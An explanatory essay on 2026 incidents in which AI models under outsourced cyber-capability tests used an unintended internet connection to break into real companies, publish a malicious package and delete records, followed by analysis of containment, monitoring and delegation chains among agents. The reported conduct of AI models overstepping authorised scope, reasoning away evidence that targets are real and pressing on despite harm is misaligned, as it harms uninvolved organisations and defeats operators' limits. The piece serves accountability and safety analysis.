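AI companies also pay outside firms to test models for dangerous abilities before release. In 2026 a fault in one firm's tests let models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google break into the computer systems of real organisations that had no part in the tests. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

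The testing firm, Irregular, has offices in Israel and the United States and works for several competing developers. It was running "capture the flag" exercises, in which a tester invents a company, hides a piece of information (the flag) in its simulated network and tells the model to break in and find it. Developers turn off some of their usual safeguards for these tests, because a filter that blocks hacking would hide how well the model can hack. Only the evaluation environment, the computers and network on which the test runs, is then left to contain the model.

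According to Irregular's post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a round of testing usually takes 48 to 72 hours and involves thousands of simulations. One scenario tested whether a model could help a dishonest employee steal data from a fictional medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers made up a name for the company, but a little-known real website already had that name. The test network also had a working internet connection, although Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models that it didn't.

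### What the models did

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and used that connection to break into a real company with the same name. The model took login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Nobody had named this company as a target, even by accident. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into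 one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The other developers have published less. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website that shared the fictional target's name. Meta's model broke into another company by exploiting a security flaw, according to Maundrill's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (2026). Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, partly by guessing login details, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

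### Months without anyone noticing

The earliest known intrusion happened in January 2026, and others followed in April and May. Anthropic discovered its own incidents only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's models had escaped from a different test and attacked Hugging Face, the platform at the centre of California's lawsuit. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three victims, one of which it was still trying to reach when it went public.

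Irregular told OpenAI about the problem on 29 July. Anthropic published its account the next day, OpenAI followed on 4 August, and Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Google said nothing publicly until 18 September, although *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told the developers concerned in late July.

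Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts that also showed internet access. These included the January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and it found the transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, before METR had read anything.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

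The victims learned of the attacks late. At least one of Anthropic's first three incidents dated from April, so an organisation could have gone about three months without knowing. Anthropic itself did not know about the January attack for at least six months, so it could not have warned the victims sooner. By September it had notified everyone affected.

Irregular passed a single fault on to several competitors, as Emergent did when it made vaccines for two rival companies in one plant. But sharing a supplier also helped the competitors, because OpenAI knew of the fault two days after Anthropic notified Irregular. A drug company that finds fraud at a shared laboratory, by contrast, can keep it secret. If anyone had noticed the open connection in January, the later intrusions would probably not have happened.

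### Who was supposed to keep the test offline?

OpenAI and Irregular agree that the tests should have been offline. OpenAI describes them as "intended to be isolated from the internet", and Irregular says it left internet access open unintentionally.

In its July account, Anthropic blames both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. These explanations are hard to reconcile. A misunderstanding could mean that somebody at Irregular knew the machines were online and thought Anthropic had agreed to it. But if nobody knew, the cause was an ordinary technical mistake, and the companies could only have misunderstood who would check.

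Poor communication seems to have been at least part of the problem, since Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers "to prevent future misunderstandings". Irregular also considers controlled internet access "at times critical" for realistic tests, so its engineers might not have treated a live connection as a fault. Anthropic probably relied on Irregular to seal the network, and Irregular probably had no clear record of what each customer expected. Neither company has published its contract or the instructions for the test, so this is an inference.

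The table divides Anthropic's tests into tasks, much as a quality agreement would.

| Task | Who could have done it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting the test network | Irregular | The network stayed online |
| Trying the connection before the test | Irregular or Anthropic | Neither found the fault |
| Telling the model which systems it may attack | Anthropic, in the prompt | The prompt set no limits |
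| Checking that the target's name was fictional | Irregular | It missed a real website |
| Watching for outside traffic during the test | Irregular or Anthropic | Neither noticed any |

Either company could have done the second and last tasks, so each could easily leave them to the other. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have checked every route to the internet beforehand, monitored the logs in real time and reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. It also thinks the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had stated that they had internet access.

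### A one-minute check and a 4% chance

The open connection should have been easy to find. An engineer could have tried to load an outside web page from one of the test machines. That check takes about a minute and doesn't depend on how often the models misbehave.

Reading transcripts is a much less efficient way to find this fault. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Irregular reports a similarly low rate, fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and says the incidents usually happened late in a run, after hundreds of steps. A sample of transcripts would probably have looked fine, as the paperwork did to the auditors who visited Semler.

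Irregular argues that automatic monitoring is also difficult, because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks and existing tools flag nearly everything. This is a fair point if the software has to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones. But in an offline test, any connection to an outside address is a fault, whatever the model does with it, so a much simpler alarm would be enough. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec called the monitoring difficulty "a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services" in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

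Irregular's argument is stronger for tests that actually need the internet. Real attackers use it, so a model that can't may look less dangerous than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in a test that began on 25 July, and models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the permitted boundary. According to OpenAI, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute had also made a mistake by not explicitly telling the models how they could use the internet. But it knew the connection was open and was monitoring it, so it found the problem in three days.

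### The vendor's fault or the model's?

Either a sealed network or a model that refused to attack real companies would have prevented the intrusions. The developers have differed on how much weight to give the unsealed network and the model's behavior, and Anthropic has changed its view.

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. It said its models had believed they were in a simulation because it had told them so. Anthropic promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone" rather than leave them to its vendor.

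In September Anthropic judged the models' conduct misaligned as well. It identified "biased reasoning", in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real, and "recklessness", in which it keeps pursuing a narrow task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

The change is based partly on experiments with Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package. Researchers restarted it from various points in its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. With clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the test, without the earlier history, the copies were much more likely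 to recognise signs of a real system.

In a replica of the test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. These figures are hard to interpret because the replica was a simulation, so models that identified it as one were correct. The research model that had stopped by itself in the original incident may have done so by chance, since it usually kept attacking when the researchers reran it.

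The findings on Opus 4.7 matter most for how developer and vendor divide the work. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. A sentence in Anthropic's prompt saying which systems were off limits might therefore have prevented the intrusion that Anthropic in July had called the most serious. The September account also says that the model deleted records, which the July account didn't mention.

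Neither company's failure excuses the other's. Irregular ran the network, but Anthropic supplied the model and had already described milder forms of both behaviours in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. A firm deciding how carefully to contain a model would want to know about such behaviour. FDA likewise faults both the owner and the contractor in the case of the drug plant with leaking seals.

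OpenAI put more of the blame on the test environment, which it said was misconfigured, and stressed that its model had not escaped by any sophisticated method. Its account of the damage relies on Irregular's investigation, so the company at fault was also the main source on the extent of the damage. OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing, including how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. Much of this belongs in a written agreement made before testing starts.

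Meta also pointed to a misconfiguration, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems were real, and that the companies suffered no damage. Google also said it did not consider the behaviour misalignment. Anthropic took a similar position in July but abandoned it after six weeks of further work. Google may be right about its own model, but outsiders cannot check this from a short statement. Anthropic at least published the Mythos 5 transcript.

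### Irregular's explanation

Irregular published its post-mortem in August. The company attributed the clash of names to "human oversight" and said it had disabled the test, reviewed the logs and made sure the affected parties were notified. It also planned more manual review and a dedicated team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Semafor had already reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tested until it had a better way to contain them.

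Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that Irregular had given three incompatible reasons for the clash of names: its staff had made a mistake, the website was too obscure to find, and new websites can appear after a test is designed. Irregular's plan to keep rechecking names would directly address only the last of these. Woodward also objected that the post-mortem lacked dates, the names of those responsible for the repairs, and criteria for judging whether the repairs had worked. An auditor at a drug plant would normally want all of these before closing a finding.

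The two sides also disagree about how many incidents there were. Irregular says that all the public disclosures concern the same underlying issue, which came from "a single evaluation scenario". Constantin largely accepts this and concludes that one badly configured test environment is mainly a supplier management problem, whereas it would be alarming news about AI if four developers had independently lost control of their models.

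But Anthropic says that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. The clash of names can't explain the malicious package, which had no real company as its target. The cases do share the open connection, but as Woodward put it, a common cause doesn't make them a single incident. Each victim still needs its own investigation. Outsiders can't reliably count the victims, because models from different developers attacked the same website.

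On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected any other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular wrote in its post-mortem that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", yet Google confirmed its incidents only in September. A testing firm has good reason to protect its clients' confidential information, but here confidentiality let each developer decide when the public would hear about attacks on other people's systems.

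### Outside investigation

METR's investigation could settle some of these disagreements. By 9 September, METR had signed an eight-week agreement with Anthropic that the two can extend. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets it interview Anthropic's employees, who are free to share confidential information. In early December, METR's home page featured its investigation of the Hugging Face attack but had nothing on Irregular's tests.

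The terms Anthropic has described are better suited to investigating the models than the vendor. Anthropic can open its own files and let its own staff talk, but it can't do the same for Irregular. Without Irregular's setup records, METR may be able to explain why Mythos 5 kept going but not why the network was online. Anthropic also chose its investigator, as the Gujarat factories chose their auditors, and METR acknowledges that AI companies give it free access to their models. But METR publishes critical findings about these companies under its own name, so it has more to lose from a lenient report than an obscure auditor would.

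Public authorities were slower to show interest in the testing firm. The Record reported that when the post-mortem came out, neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had notified any regulator, though the intrusions could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

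A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September, mostly prompted by the Hugging Face attack. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, wants to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes his principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". In the Irregular cases, it isn't obvious which company "broke it", because one company's model went through a connection that another had left open. Under joint liability, as in the new European product rules, a victim wouldn't have to settle that question first.

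### Why the duty didn't survive

One of the three conditions for a duty to survive outsourcing, a named holder, seems to have been missing here. None of the published accounts names anyone who had to confirm, before each test, that the network was offline. Irregular's promise to document each setup suggests that the existing arrangements didn't make this clear.

A lack of information or power was less of a problem. Irregular controlled the network and could have disconnected it. Anthropic couldn't see everything at its vendor, but it had the transcripts and found three incidents within about a day of starting to look. The accountability horizon is a poor excuse here because the evidence was in Anthropic's own files, but Anthropic had no routine that required anyone to check them.

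The organisations whose systems the models entered were the first to suffer the consequences. Irregular has had bad publicity and had to pause some of its tests, but Anthropic and OpenAI both thanked it publicly and plan to keep working with it. Anthropic describes its approach as a "blameless postmortem", a common practice in software engineering that encourages people to report mistakes by not punishing them. This may well have helped, since Anthropic's reports are franker than anyone else's. But a company that accepts responsibility voluntarily can later stop accepting it, which the sponsor of a drug trial can't do.

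Anthropic has since set requirements that outside testers must meet before running unreleased models without the usual safeguards. For an offline test, a useful requirement would be that a named Anthropic employee can't start the run until someone has tried and failed to reach the internet from inside the network, and recorded the result.

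## What changes when the contractor is an AI agent?

After the break-ins during Irregular's tests, an investigator could ask its engineers what they had understood about the internet connection. When one AI agent passes work to another, there may be no person on either side to ask. The work still passes down a chain, as it does from a drug company to its contractor and then to a subcontractor, but it can reach the end in seconds. An agent in the middle also has no money or job to lose if it passes on the wrong instructions.

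### How an agent hands work on

An agent with a large task usually breaks it into smaller ones, does some itself, and sends the rest to other agents or online services. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes three common arrangements. Agents can work in sequence, each taking over the previous one's output. A supervising agent can call on specialist agents, or a "swarm" of agents can work at the same time and pass jobs among themselves. In all three, the receiving agent generally has only the information in the message and any files it can access.

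Suppose the hospital manager asks an AI agent to find an operator for tonight's shift at the scan desk. The operator must have had training on the current version of the software, the shift may cost no more than €400, and the manager wants to see the operator's name before anyone makes the booking. The hospital's agent writes a shift description and passes it to a scheduling agent, which contacts the staffing agency's agent. That agent passes the search to a fourth agent, which sends a shortlist to a fifth to check the training records. A sixth makes the booking.

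Each agent can write a sensible message and still easily leave out the purpose of a requirement. The manager insists on training in the current version because the vendor has changed what one of the warnings means. The shift description doesn't include this reason, so an agent that can't find anyone with the new training may accept last year's certificate as near enough. An agent can also drop a limit when it summarizes, for example by shortening "trained on the current version" to "trained on the scan system".

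Authority can also grow as a task passes from one agent to another. The manager allowed the first agent only to propose a name, but the booking agent receives a vacancy, a candidate and a start time, and makes the booking. The agency may know only that the request came from the hospital's account, so even if its agent had a question, it couldn't identify whom to ask.

People lose instructions in the same way, but some ask awkward questions. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind worry that agents won't ask them. They use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. For current AI models, this includes nearly anything that their safety training and standing instructions don't forbid. A small misunderstanding can therefore pass through several agents, each acting as "an unthinking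 router". Tomašev and colleagues want agents to query requests that are permitted but ambiguous.

### What survives six handovers

The manager's order goes through six handovers, counting the one from the manager to the hospital's agent. Suppose each handover preserves the words "current version" with a probability of 0.95, and a loss at one handover doesn't make a loss at another more or less likely. The chance that the restriction reaches the booking agent is then

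0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

On about one night in four, the booking agent never learns of the restriction. The manager gave three restrictions, and if each has the same chance of getting through, independently of the others, all three reach the agent only about 40% of the time. The 0.95 is an assumption, but the example shows how quickly a low error rate compounds.

Now suppose a check at each handover repairs half the losses. The chance of losing the restriction at any one handover falls from 0.05 to 0.025, and the restriction survives with a probability of

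0.975⁶ ≈ 0.86

A single check at the end could do better. If it compared the proposed booking with the manager's original order and caught nine in ten cases where the restriction had been lost, the booking would respect the restriction about 97% of the time. But the checker would need to see the original order, which an agent at the end of the chain often can't.

The calculation assumes that the agents make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they all run on the same model. In the extreme case, the model always overlooks the restriction in the 5% of orders that use a certain wording and never in the rest. The restriction then survives all six handovers 95% of the time, rather than 74%. But checks by the same model are useless, because it overlooks the restriction in the same orders as the agents did. If ten hospitals copy an order with that wording, all ten will lose the restriction.

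Real chains probably fall somewhere between these cases. Tomašev and colleagues call heavy reliance on a few models a "cognitive monoculture" and warn that one flaw could cause failures in many places at once. Using a different model as the checker helps only partly. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a different model may still rely on the same incomplete record. If the shift description no longer includes the word "current", any model that checks the booking against that description will approve it.

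### A contractor with nothing to lose

If the staffing agency sends an untrained operator, the hospital can sue the agency or switch to another agency, and the agency can discipline whoever made the booking. The hospital can switch off an AI agent, but the agent has no assets for a court to take and no career to damage. Fear of the consequences can therefore make only the people and companies behind the agent careful.

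Many copies of an agent can also run at once, so a flaw in a booking agent may affect shifts at a thousand hospitals in one night, whereas a careless booking clerk affects one agency. A correction can reach all the copies just as quickly.

The drug industry's control over subcontracting is hard to copy for AI agents because they can subcontract so quickly. Under the European manufacturing rules, a client evaluates and approves a subcontractor before the contractor passes it any work. An AI agent can bring in five others within seconds. A person can't evaluate each one in that time, so the hospital would have to set conditions in advance, such as a list of permitted agents, and have software enforce them.

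In some ways an agent is easier to supervise than a person. The hospital could try it on 500 invented vacancies before giving it a real one, a test no staffing agency would accept. After a failure, researchers can restart an agent from a saved point and change one piece of evidence at a time, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to transfer responsibility along with the work. They propose "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent hands over a job only if somebody can verify the result, and otherwise keeps dividing the job until each part can be verified. For example, "find a good operator" is too vague to verify, but anyone can check whether a certificate names version 4 of the software. However, further division may lengthen the chain of handovers. If a restriction has a 95% chance of being preserved at each handover, it will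 remain intact after twelve handovers only about 54% of the time.

Agents would then bid for the jobs in a market. Software called a smart contract would hold the payment until the client or a third party had verified the work.

If agent A hires B and B hires C, A has no contract with C and may be unable to monitor it. Under the proposal, B checks C's work and sends A a signed report, and A judges how well B does this. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims against B and B claims against C. B can't excuse itself by blaming C, just as a drug's owner can't by blaming its contractor.

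A signature proves who wrote a report but not that the report is true. Changzhou SPL, which supplied Baxter's heparin, rated a workshop "unacceptable" but used its material anyway, so a signed assurance from the plant would have been worth little. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring. That would help, but it again raises the question of who chooses and pays the certifier.

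In a long chain of agents, the person who gave the original order can't realistically audit the fifth agent down. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points set in advance at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. An agent that accepts liability in effect insures the user against the other agents' failures. Actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or making a financial trade, would need stricter firebreaks.

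At the hospital, the staffing agency's agent might reach a firebreak before it passes the search to another agent. If it accepts liability and the operator it finds misses a bleed on the brain, it can't compensate the patient, because it owns nothing. The agent's acceptance of liability is therefore useful only if it binds an insurer or a company that can pay.

Tomašev and colleagues partly address this by making agents post a bond before they start. The job counts as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period and posts a matching bond. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the agent that did the job may lose its bond. In one example, an agent offers to do a job for $5 and posts a 50-cent bond.

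A 50-cent bond might still deter carelessness. If the company running the agent could save 10 cents by skipping the training check, it would expect to lose money by doing so if it thought it would be caught more than one time in five. But 50 cents would not meaningfully compensate a patient with a €200,000 claim. A bond large enough to cover that claim would be impractical for a $5 job, so the money would have to come from insurance. Tomašev and colleagues expect insurers to protect participants in these markets, but the patient was not a participant.

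Another weakness is that the hospital might discover the missing training weeks after the period for challenges has ended. Under the proposal, the agent's reputation score would then fall, but it would keep the money. A lower score gives the agent a reason to behave only if future clients check the score and the operator can't relaunch the agent under a new name.

The agent's other option is to stop and ask, which returns the decision to somebody who can answer for it. But suppose the agent asks the manager, "Book this operator, certified on the scan system, for €380?" The manager will probably say yes, because nothing in the question shows that the word "current" has been dropped. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that people who get too many requests stop reading them. They would let routine work through and require more thought from the human when the stakes or the uncertainty are high.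 They also warn against putting a person in the chain merely to absorb the blame. To avoid that, a firebreak would have to show the manager the original order next to the proposed booking.

### Permissions that agents can't reword

Some restrictions needn't depend on agents repeating them correctly. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a digital credential that identifies the agent and the person it acts for and lists what that person has allowed it to do. The credential is cryptographically signed, so any service the agent contacts can check that it is genuine and unaltered.

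The usual methods for giving software access to an account don't suit chains of agents. OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for granting access, such as letting an app read somebody's calendar. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to give consent and that there is a single handover, from one program to one service. Agents often act long after the person has left, and they call several services in turn. Without changes to the standard, an agent has to reuse the person's access token, which makes it look like the person, or hold a broad permanent key. Either way, the records no longer reliably show who did what.

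*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a token that names both the agent and the person who delegated the task. A proposed standard, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), covers longer chains of delegation. It requires systems to validate the whole chain, and an agent can never pass on more permission than it has. It also recommends time limits and allows a maximum chain length.

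The hospital manager's credential could allow the agents to propose an operator for up to €400 but not to book one. If the booking service checks the credential, it would block any booking until the manager approved it, even if all six agents had forgotten that approval was required. The earlier arithmetic would then no longer apply to the price limit or the approval requirement.

The requirement for current training is harder to enforce. Software can check it if the training records list version numbers and come from a source the hospital trusts, but if the only record is a signed attendance sheet, a person still has to decide whether the training is current. Writing the purpose of a restriction into a permission is harder still. An agent with valid credentials can also misuse them, for instance if a malicious web page tricks it.

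Other services can also learn from a credential what an agent can't do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs into a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The records include a video from a specialist, but the agent reads only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat that everyone overlooks. If the credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have requested that a human review the video.

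Tomašev and colleagues reviewed the protocols that agents use to communicate in February 2026 and found that they offered only some of this. A2A, Google's protocol for exchanges between agents, accepted a task as complete once an agent marked it complete. MCP, Anthropic's protocol for connecting models to tools, had no built-in way to limit a tool to read-only access.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its framework in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance for organisations that build their own agents or use someone else's. IMDA issued a revised version in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

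The framework holds the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, accountable for what the agents do. Each agent should have a unique identity that links it to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. People shouldn't be able to give an agent access that they don't have themselves. An agent's permissions should be as narrow as the task allows, should expire, and generally shouldn't be transferable to another agent. If the hospital's agent hires another, the second agent would therefore need its own permission instead of using the first one's.

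IMDA admits that current identity systems work poorly when agents create sub-agents or act for several people with different permissions. Its own rule also leaves a gap, because it allows a supervising agent to be accountable for another agent. Unless somebody traces each supervising agent back to a person or department, the hospital's register could look in order even though it lists only agents as accountable for other agents.

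An agent should need a person's approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour. Each approval request should be short and make the risk clear. Because people tend to trust a system that has been reliable so far, IMDA suggests monitoring how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. For example, a manager who approves every booking within two seconds probably isn't reading the requests.

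Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, sorts the requests to its internal IT desk by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

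The drug company MSD has a blunter rule for outside agents. By default, agents built into a vendor's software may act only within that vendor's platform. MSD reasons that the vendor has probably tested its agent there but may not have tested it on other companies' systems. The rule is somewhat less convenient, but it avoids handovers that nobody has examined.

IMDA advises organisations that use agents from outside suppliers to settle each side's obligations in a contract and to ask for records of what the agents do. If the terms leave gaps, it advises them to reconsider whether the risk is acceptable. This works well for a bank, but a small company usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms.

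### What the contracts assign to users

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The tools range from assistants that suggest a line of code to agents that plan and make changes across a whole program. The documents consistently give users rights in the output and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful.

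OpenAI's terms, for example, require users to evaluate output for accuracy. Anthropic's consumer terms say that people use the service "solely at your own risk" and cap the company's liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains go further and require users to cover certain losses or legal claims that users cause the companies. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over output, but not if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) looked at generative AI services more broadly and found that all the terms it examined made users liable for outputs and none made the provider liable.

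There is a reasonable case for making the user responsible for checking the output when a programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it, because the programmer knows what the program is for and the tool's maker doesn't. The case is weaker when an agent changes forty files overnight. Treude observes that the terms treat delegating work to an agent as using a tool, however much the agent did by itself. The user must still check the work but may have lost much of the knowledge and control needed to do so.

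These terms also undercut liability firebreaks. When an agent accepts full liability at a firebreak, its maker's standard contract still disclaims that liability. The agent's promise would have force only if the maker or another company signed different terms.

### Who approved the change?

Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared such terms with the documentation of four coding agents and of the platforms they work on. In software teams, somebody normally reviews and approves a proposed change before it becomes part of the program, and this leaves records. Farrag and Saber found no record described in the documentation that could show that users had done the checking their contracts require.

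Cursor is a clear example. Its terms make the user responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions, but it also offers a product that can evaluate a change and approve it if the risk falls below a threshold the user set in advance. The user is still responsible under the terms, but the record shows an approval either way, so someone investigating a failure couldn't tell from it whether a person had examined the change.

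GitHub's coding agent can't approve or merge its own changes, so a person must review and merge them. This is a stronger safeguard, although the audit log records that somebody submitted a review but not whether the review approved the change. The terms for individual users explicitly require them to review, test and validate output. Farrag and Saber found no such duty in the main documents for large business customers, though other law may still impose one.

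The study covers only what companies publish, so it doesn't show what programmers do. Approvals were also weak evidence before agents existed, because a hurried reviewer can click "approve" without reading anything. Now an approval may have had no reviewer at all. US federal prosecutors ask whether a company's records permit a reliable account of what its people and its AI did, and such an approval wouldn't provide one.

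### People who never hired the agent

An agent's mistake often harms someone other than the person who gave it the task. If the booking agent gives a shift to the wrong operator, the right operator loses a night's pay and a patient may wait until morning for treatment. Neither would know that an agent was involved, whereas Jake Moffatt knew that Air Canada's chatbot had given him the wrong answer.

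Shi and DiFranzo looked for evidence of safeguards in 63 public papers, technical documents and other sources about agents. Thirty clearly acknowledged that agents could affect people other than the user, but they rarely described any way for those people to learn what had happened or challenge it.

| Feature | Clearly described, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| A check before a consequential action | 6 |
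| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge the action | 1 |

Only one source clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was about AI design in general, not a working agent. Many others mentioned safeguards without enough detail to show how they worked. The sources weren't a representative sample, one person did the main coding, and companies may have unpublished safeguards, so the figures don't show how many agents lack these features. Judging by these sources, though, developers seem to describe what an agent did much more readily than how anyone could put it right.

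Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each consequential action a reference number that affected people can use to request a review, without seeing the agent's full records. At the hospital, the operator who lost the shift could receive a message with the number, the reason for the decision and the name of the department responsible. This would cost little, but somebody in that department would need the authority to restore the shift or pay the operator for it.

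### The agent that never mentioned validation

A drug company has tried to blame an AI agent for its own ignorance of the law. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter of 2 April, concerns a small Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs. The company told inspectors that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its product specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each product.

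FDA cited the company for failing to review AI-drafted documents for accuracy and for compliance with good manufacturing practice. It didn't object to drafting them with AI. The company had also sold drugs without first validating its process (showing that it worked reliably). When inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

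The plant had problems besides its use of AI. Inspectors found insects and filth, and the company hadn't tested its finished products for harmful microbes. By the time the FDA sent the letter, the company had stopped making drugs.

If the company starts again and uses AI for this work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear whatever the agent produces. Elsewhere in the letter, FDA repeats that it regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer, but it treats the agent as an aid whose output the company must check, rather than as a contractor. A human consultant who had given the same bad advice might have had to explain it to the client, but here only the company had to answer for it.

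In the review that FDA requires, a reviewer who knew the right temperature for a procedure would catch a wrong one. An omission like the missing validation plan is harder to catch, because the plan wouldn't be among the documents for review. The reviewer would have to know, without relying on the agent, that the law required one.

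## Could AI contractors be approved and inspected as drug contractors are?

FDA's inspectors could visit Purolea's plant and question the company, which is how the agency learned that Purolea had left its paperwork to AI agents. The public learned of it because FDA publishes its warning letters. No government agency routinely inspects the firms that test AI models or label their data, or publishes findings about them. A legislature could give an agency that job. It would be more feasible than judging whether a model is safe, because inspectors would mostly check simpler things, such as whether a network was sealed or a rater had been trained.

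### Four powers that a contract can't create

A drug company can write audits, records and vetoes into its contracts. But only a government can keep a compulsory register of contractors, inspect them without an invitation, publish its findings and bar their products from the market.

Every plant that makes drugs for the American market must register with FDA each year, including plants that work only for other companies. Registration gives inspectors a list of places to visit, but it isn't approval. In the EU, a contract manufacturer needs its own manufacturing authorisation, which national authorities grant only after checking its premises and staff. Neither the US nor the EU generally licenses firms that run clinical trials, though sites that run bioequivalence studies for American generics must identify themselves to FDA every year.

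The FDA can inspect a contractor without the owner's permission, and since 2012 American law has treated drugs from a plant that delays or denies an inspection as adulterated. Unlike a client's auditor, a government inspector doesn't work for a company with a product to launch. But government inspectors still miss problems, as they did at Synapse, which inspectors from several countries had found compliant.

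A company choosing a contractor can read FDA's warning letters online and check a European database to see which plants have passed or failed inspections, so it can find out about problems that a previous client kept quiet.

A client that discovers fraud can drop the contractor but can't stop others from hiring it, as a government can. The FDA blocked Changzhou SPL's heparin at the border, and under a 1992 law it can debar people convicted of certain crimes connected with drug approval. Drug companies may not use a debarred person's services in any capacity, and a company applying for approval must certify that it hasn't done so.

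AI has only partial equivalents of these powers.

| Power | Nearest equivalent for AI | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Registration or licensing | EU governments designate "notified bodies" to assess some high-risk systems | Annotation vendors and most testing firms |
| Inspection | Regulators and prosecutors can demand documents when they suspect a breach of some other law | Routine visits to contractors |
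| Published findings | Developers and some evaluators publish reports | Whatever the developer keeps confidential |
| Exclusion | EU authorities can order a non-compliant system off the market | The contractor, which can keep working for other clients |

The two European entries will matter little until the AI Act's postponed high-risk duties begin.

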